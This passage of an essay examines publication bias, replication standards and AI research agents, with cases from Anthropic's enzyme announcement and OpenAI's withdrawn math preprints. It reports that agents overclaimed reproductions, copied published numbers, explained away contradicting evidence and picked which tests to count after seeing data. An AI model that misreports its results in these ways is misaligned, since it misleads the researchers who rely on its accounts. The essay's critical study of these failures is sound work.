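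The failures in FIRE-Bench resemble those behind earlier measurement artifacts. One task was to test whether language models show racial bias in medical decisions. The original researchers first removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the answers. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, so they had no clean baseline. Results also varied widely between runs. On another task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give.

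Agents are also unreliable judges of their own success. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents claimed 128 reproductions, but an automatic auditor confirmed 73. One model claimed 43 reproductions when it had 10, and another claimed 19 when it had 27.

Access to the original paper can make an agent better at matching published results but worse at noticing when a result cannot be reproduced. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code were missing. Claude Code recognized all of them without the paper but only 63 percent with it, and in the other cases it tended to copy the published number. Access to the paper still slightly improved its overall score on the 221 tasks.

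All of these tests treat the published result as correct, so an agent that found a real artifact in one of the papers would lose points for disagreeing. Salunkhe and colleagues report 76 runs in which the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number, and they could not tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper was responsible. Very few tests call for new observations, though *ReplicatorBench* (2026) asks agents to replicate 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences without supplying the new data. A test of the ability that matters most here would mix sound studies with studies containing a known artifact and score agents on telling them apart.

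### A standard for journals and laboratories

A journal or laboratory could call a result independently replicated if the second study met four conditions.

1. **It changed the suspected parts.** The report lists everything the two studies share, including instruments, suppliers, calibrations, datasets, code and language models. For every rival explanation still open, the second study replaced the part that would be to blame.
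2. **The replicator did not inherit the first team's thinking.** *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent loses independence if it reads the first one's code, reasoning or tests. The replicator should receive the claim and a written method, without the code or the numerical result. If both teams use agents, the models should come from different developers.
3. **The replicator passed a calibration.** Before the real test, it examined samples in random order, some blank and some with a planted effect of the claimed size. If each sample has an even chance of being blank, someone guessing would get ten in a row right about once in 1,000 tries.
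4. **Somebody else fixed the criteria.** A person outside both teams decided beforehand which results would count as success, failure or no verdict, and the journal publishes the outcome in each case.

A drawback of the second condition is that agents fail much more often without the original code. The calibration reduces the effect of these failures by excluding the result of any replicator that cannot find a planted effect. After submitting its answer, the replicator can open the original code to find out why the two results differ.

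OPERA's second run would not have met the first condition. ICARUS would have met it for the fiber but not for the GPS link, and would have had to report that. Two copies of one agent analyzing the same file would meet almost none of the conditions.

Few laboratories would have the resources to replicate every result independently. They could reserve independent replication for claims that others intend to build on, and describe the rest accurately as rerun or as repeated with the same pipeline.

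## What rewards false claims and what corrects them

Most claims are never tested by a replication that meets those four conditions. They gain acceptance because several published studies seem to support them, and authors and journals choose which studies to publish partly based on the results. This gives false claims an advantage even when everyone involved is honest.

### How a false claim becomes accepted

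*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how a scientific community comes to accept a claim as fact or drop it. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, usually with different experiments rather than exact repeats. Each test supports a false claim with probability α and fails to support a true one with probability β. Researchers publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones. Readers revise their belief after each publication without allowing for the unpublished results. Testing ends when belief is high enough that the community treats the claim as fact, or low enough that it drops the claim.

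The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each published result multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

positive result: (1 − β)/α

negative result: β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 12, and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.42. One positive result therefore cancels almost three negative ones. This weighting is correct if researchers publish every result, because a false claim then produces 19 negative results for every positive one.

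Suppose researchers test a false claim 1,000 times and get 50 positive results by chance and 950 negative ones. If they publish all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see about two negative results for each positive one. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.42, so one positive and two negatives multiply the odds by 12 × 0.42², or about 2.1. Readers therefore grow more confident in the claim even though most of the published results contradict it.

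For these error rates and a strict standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim is likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20 percent as likely to be published as positive ones. The table gives rough figures calculated from the model's equations, assuming that readers start with 50 percent belief in the claim, accept it at 99.9 percent and reject it at 0.1 percent.

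| Share of negative results published | Negative results in print for each positive one | Chance that a false claim becomes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | about 85% |
| 15% | 2.9 | about 50% |
| 20% | 3.8 | about 20% |
| 30% | 5.7 | about 4% |
| 100% | 19 | under 0.1% |

Publication rates are hard to measure because unpublished studies leave few traces. Drug trials are an exception, since companies have to register them. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive. Only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative, and another 5 were published with their results recast as positive. Negative studies thus had about 13 percent of the positive studies' chance of being published accurately. That is below the threshold of about 15 percent, under which a false claim in the table would be more likely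 than not to be accepted. With better tests, which missed a true effect 20 percent of the time instead of 40, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent, and readers would reject most false claims even at the antidepressant rate.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not solve the problem. If each new publication moves belief in the wrong direction on average, waiting for more publications moves it further in that direction. Nissen and colleagues found that, with a false positive rate of 25 percent, stricter standards of evidence made false claims more likely to be accepted whenever researchers published fewer than about 30 percent of their negative results.

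In the model, true claims almost always become accepted. The model leaves out some protections against false claims. Researchers may lose interest in a claim that keeps producing mixed results, and they may need less evidence to drop a claim than to accept it.

#### Artifacts in the model

Readers in the basic model know how often tests give false positives. Nissen and colleagues also tried a version in which readers assume a rate of 5 percent, but unreported comparisons, faulty software or poorly validated instruments make the real rate higher. At a real rate of 25 percent, some false claims became accepted even when researchers published every result.

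A shared artifact could push the rate even higher. In the example above, belief rises on average once more than about 26 percent of the published results are positive. If a third of the laboratories testing a false claim bought the same contaminated chemical, and it produced the expected effect every time, their results alone would exceed that level. Publishing the negative results would then not be enough, because readers would also need to know which positive results were obtained with the same supplier's chemical.

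### When agents build on one another's papers

Nissen and colleagues wrote about people, and what follows for research agents is conjecture.

Agents could reach a false consensus faster. In the model, belief changes with each publication rather than with time, and three positive results in a row raise it from 50 percent to above 99.9 percent. A group of agents could produce three papers in a day, before anyone outside the group had read the first.

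Agents could also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one agent reports a positive result, a second assumes that result is true and gets a consistent answer, and a third reanalyzes the first agent's data. A reader who treats the three papers as separate tests will again be more than 99.9 percent confident in the result, but the papers contain only one independent test, which justifies about 92 percent confidence. People make this mistake too, but a human specialist in a small field often knows whose data a paper relies on, while an agent that reads thousands of abstracts may not check.

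There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Nissen and colleagues point out that researchers have little incentive to spend weeks turning a failed experiment into a paper. An agent can write one up in minutes, so the share of negative results in print could rise well above 20 percent. False claims also tend to conflict with other accepted facts as people build on them, as Chang's inverted protein structures did with the structure from Locher's group. Agents that quickly derived the consequences of a claim might find such a conflict sooner. This would help only if somebody treated the conflict as a reason to doubt the earlier paper, and in AutoResearchEval agents often explained such signs away.

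### Anthropic's enzyme announcement

On September 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search in which the company's model "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defense against viruses that relies on an array of repeated DNA sequences, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

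*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search in more detail. The scientists asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before it reported the pattern, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked them against systems that biologists already knew, and looked through published papers.

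The pattern is an array of 3 to 21 repeats beside the enzyme's gene and a partner gene. Anthropic's scientists found that cells read the array out as separate short RNAs. In other researchers' published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and Anthropic states that nobody knows what the system does.

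#### The easy part

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington also suggested that AI companies set a high bar now, so people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

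The article described the search itself more favorably, as legitimate scientific work that narrowed 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring. It described a general-purpose chatbot's ability to do this as notable, but called the contribution help with laboratory grunt work rather than a discovery.

Anthropic can reply that CRISPR research began with somebody noticing strange repeats, an example its announcement uses. Noticing them was a necessary first step, but CRISPR became important because later researchers found out how it worked. Most odd patterns in DNA probably lead to nothing comparable, and nobody can yet tell whether this one will.

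#### Who saw it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied these enzymes for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. Mestre had regularly discussed the research with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied it, but Mestre stopped using Claude.

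Outsiders have little basis for deciding between them. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites session transcripts as showing that Claude recognized the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agent did during the search, but they would not show whether something in the model's training had made the agent more likely to look there. Settling that would require a record of the training data.

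If Mestre's team found the pattern independently, Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker, but the pattern is more likely to be real. If the model had learned about the pattern from Mestre's chats, the second report would add much less evidence for it.

#### An anomaly or a discovery

Nobody has shown that the pattern is an artifact. Errors in assembling DNA fragments could create false repeats in a database, but the short RNAs from infected bacteria make that unlikely here. The dispute is about when a researcher may call an anomaly a discovery.

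Anthropic's announcement says Claude discovered an enzyme system, while the abstract of Anthropic's preprint ends with the more modest statement that language models can "detect anomalies" and "initiate biological discoveries". The abstract's wording fits the evidence better. There is good evidence that the repeats exist and that infected cells copy them into RNA. It is a reasonable hypothesis that the repeats form a working system with the enzyme, but the scientists have yet to test it.

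Anthropic had an obvious reason to prefer the stronger word, because it was announcing a new laboratory and selling the model that did the search. University press offices have similar reasons, and NASA held a press conference for arsenic-based life. Unlike them, a company that makes research agents also advertises its product with each discovery it announces. OPERA's result was at least as surprising, but its team called it an anomaly, though newspapers ignored the distinction.

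### One sign error in three proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 unsolved problems. A day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, based on the company's notice, that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

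OpenAI had warned in its release notes that results without a formal, computer-checkable version might contain mistakes, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). It also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and others to state an assumption more clearly, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

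The mistake was in the reasoning and was not a measurement artifact, since nobody had measured anything. It is relevant because it spread from one paper to others that relied on it. The fault in Chang's program spread the same way and lasted more than five years.

The A-Lab's correction came more than two years after the first objections, while OpenAI's withdrawals took less than a day. Much of the difference comes from the subject matter. A mathematician who finds a wrong sign can point to the line, and the writer can check it in minutes. The A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct X-ray patterns from published graphs, and the two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target material. OpenAI also controlled its own repository, whereas the A-Lab team had to satisfy a journal and its reviewers.

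Incentives probably mattered too. Three manuscripts are 0.4 percent of OpenAI's release, so withdrawing them did the company little harm and showed that it responded to criticism. The number of new compounds, by contrast, was the A-Lab paper's main result. A laboratory that publishes hundreds of claims at once loses little by withdrawing a few, which makes honest correction easier but also weakens the incentive to check each claim before release.

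A fast correction does not show that the remaining manuscripts are sound. Chen reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and an expert may need far longer than that to check one. According to 金融界, a group of professional mathematicians objected to the release, saying that no mathematician had asked for the work and calling the publication of over 700 documents at once a display of power. They urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny and would correct errors or withdraw papers it could not repair.

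### Publishing failed tests

The most direct remedy in the model is to publish more negative results. Researchers need not publish all of them. Nissen and colleagues examined what happens if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains support. If *b* is the publication rate when nobody believes the claim and *q* is the current belief, they set

publication rate = *b* + *q*(1 − *b*)

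With *b* at 10 percent, the rate is 55 percent when belief is at 50 percent, and 91 percent when belief is at 90 percent. Many false claims then fail before they become accepted. Something like this may happen already, because a failed test of a popular idea is newsworthy. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on whether symmetrical animals attract more mates all reported strong effects, and more negative findings appeared once the idea was established. A journal could also guarantee space for competent tests that fail to support a claim it has published. Nissen and colleagues write that such papers now rarely appear in journals as prestigious as those that published the original claim.

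The drawbacks include the time it takes to write the papers and the larger literature that everyone then has to search. Agents reduce the writing time but make the literature larger still. They also create a new problem, because their tests often fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. The best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced 15 percent of published results when it had to write its own code. If journals published every such attempt and readers took each at face value, belief in many true claims would fall, because 15 percent is below the 26 percent needed for belief to rise in the example above. An agent that reports a failed test should therefore have to pass the same calibration as a replicator.

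Publishing failed leads is also useful. Mestre's unpublished work did not appear in any literature search, so the agent could not have known that somebody might have seen the pattern before. A short public note would have established priority and avoided much of the argument, though competitors would also have learned where to look.

### Review before the results

A journal can also have a study reviewed before anyone knows the result. In this format, called a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods, and if they accept the study, the journal commits to publishing whatever it finds. In the model, this raises the publication rate for negative results to the rate for positive ones.

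Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports in 2021. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but 44 percent of the registered reports. Some of that gap may exist because authors choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, but it seems too large for that to be the whole explanation.

Reviewers who approve the plan for a registered report cannot see a contaminated sample or a loose connector, so the report can still contain an artifact. They can, however, insist on a null test and on deciding beforehand what happens if it fails. Review also takes weeks or months, which is tolerable before a two-year experiment but seems far too long before a 21-hour search. An exploratory search like Anthropic's also has no hypothesis to review. It would make more sense to let agents explore freely and to require prior review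 for the experiment that tests what they found, such as one testing whether the new enzyme acts on the RNAs.

### Run records and the number of attempts

The best direct evidence for any remedy discussed here is the test by Luo and colleagues, in which an automatic auditor caught many more flawed projects once it could read the logs and code. If a journal required run records, an agent's operator would have little extra work, since the software writes them anyway. The bigger problems are that the records can contain patients' data or trade secrets, and that someone has to take the time to read them.

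The record should include the number of hypotheses the agent tried, so that readers can correct for it. The agent should not do the counting, because agents in the simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues decided which tests to count after seeing the data. Software that logs every comparison would be more reliable, though people would still disagree about whether two versions of one analysis count as one test or two.

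Strict correction also requires more data. For 200 tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00025, and a study needs about 2.6 times as many observations to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting the same effect. A laboratory can avoid most of this increase by using one set of data to choose a hypothesis and a fresh set to test only that hypothesis.

### Paying people to find errors

Reviewers usually work without pay, and critics of published papers may make enemies. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. The ERROR project at the University of Bern, which began in 2024, applies the idea to science by paying reviewers to check published papers and adding a bonus for the errors they find.

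There is little evidence yet on whether paying reviewers for the errors they find improves a literature. The cost depends on how rare errors are. Suppose one paper in ten has a fatal error, a reviewer finds it half the time, and a thorough check takes $1,000 worth of work. A reviewer paid only for errors would need $20,000 per error to break even. That may be reasonable for a paper that a drug trial depends on, but not for most others.

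Rewards would also favor errors that people can find without laboratory work, such as the sign error in OpenAI's proofs and Chang's swapped columns. By contrast, Reaves and colleagues had to obtain and grow the bacterium to show that arsenate washes out of DNA. A fund meant to catch artifacts would have to pay for laboratory work before anyone knew whether there was an error. Agents could search for the first kind of error at low cost, but they would submit many false reports, and an expert would have to judge each one. A small deposit, refunded if the report has merit, might discourage the worst of these.

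### Rules on AI-written papers

Publishers' first rules deal mainly with authorship. Since 2023, the committee of editors whose guidelines most medical journals follow has held that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The preprint server arXiv adopted a similar position that January and asked authors to report significant use of tools that generate text. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to write. The conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper instead required an AI system as first author.

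Naming a responsible person is worthwhile, because an agent loses nothing when a journal retracts its paper. But such rules do not require authors to say how the result was checked. An author can disclose that an agent ran the whole study and still submit an artifact, while a careful author may not disclose this for fear that editors will think less of the paper. A rule aimed at artifacts would require authors to report details such as which null tests the agent ran, whether those tests could have failed, and how many hypotheses it tried. This information is just as useful for judging work by people.

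### The burden on honest work

Each of these rules takes up honest researchers' time, and careless researchers can often meet the formal requirements without being more careful. Small laboratories would suffer most, because they have nobody to prepare records or negotiate with reviewers. Delaying a true claim can also do harm, for example when patients are waiting for a treatment. These are good objections to any rule that applies to every result regardless of its importance.

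By the model's rough estimate, with the error rates used above, a true claim needs about five tests to become accepted if researchers publish a tenth of their negative results, and about seven if they publish all of them. That delay is modest compared with the benefit, at least where a test takes weeks, because publishing all negative results lowers the chance of accepting a false claim from 85 percent to almost nothing. In particle physics or long clinical trials, two more tests might take a decade.

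Delaying a claim is also easier to accept if the data are released immediately. Anthropic could have released the same sequences, transcripts and RNA measurements on the same day under a title that called the repeats an unexplained pattern. Other biologists could have started work on the enzyme just as soon. But the headline would have been less impressive and journalists might have paid less attention, so a voluntary rule of this kind would be hard to keep. Journals and funders could make it easier by giving researchers credit for a well-documented anomaly that others later explain, so that they need not call it a discovery.
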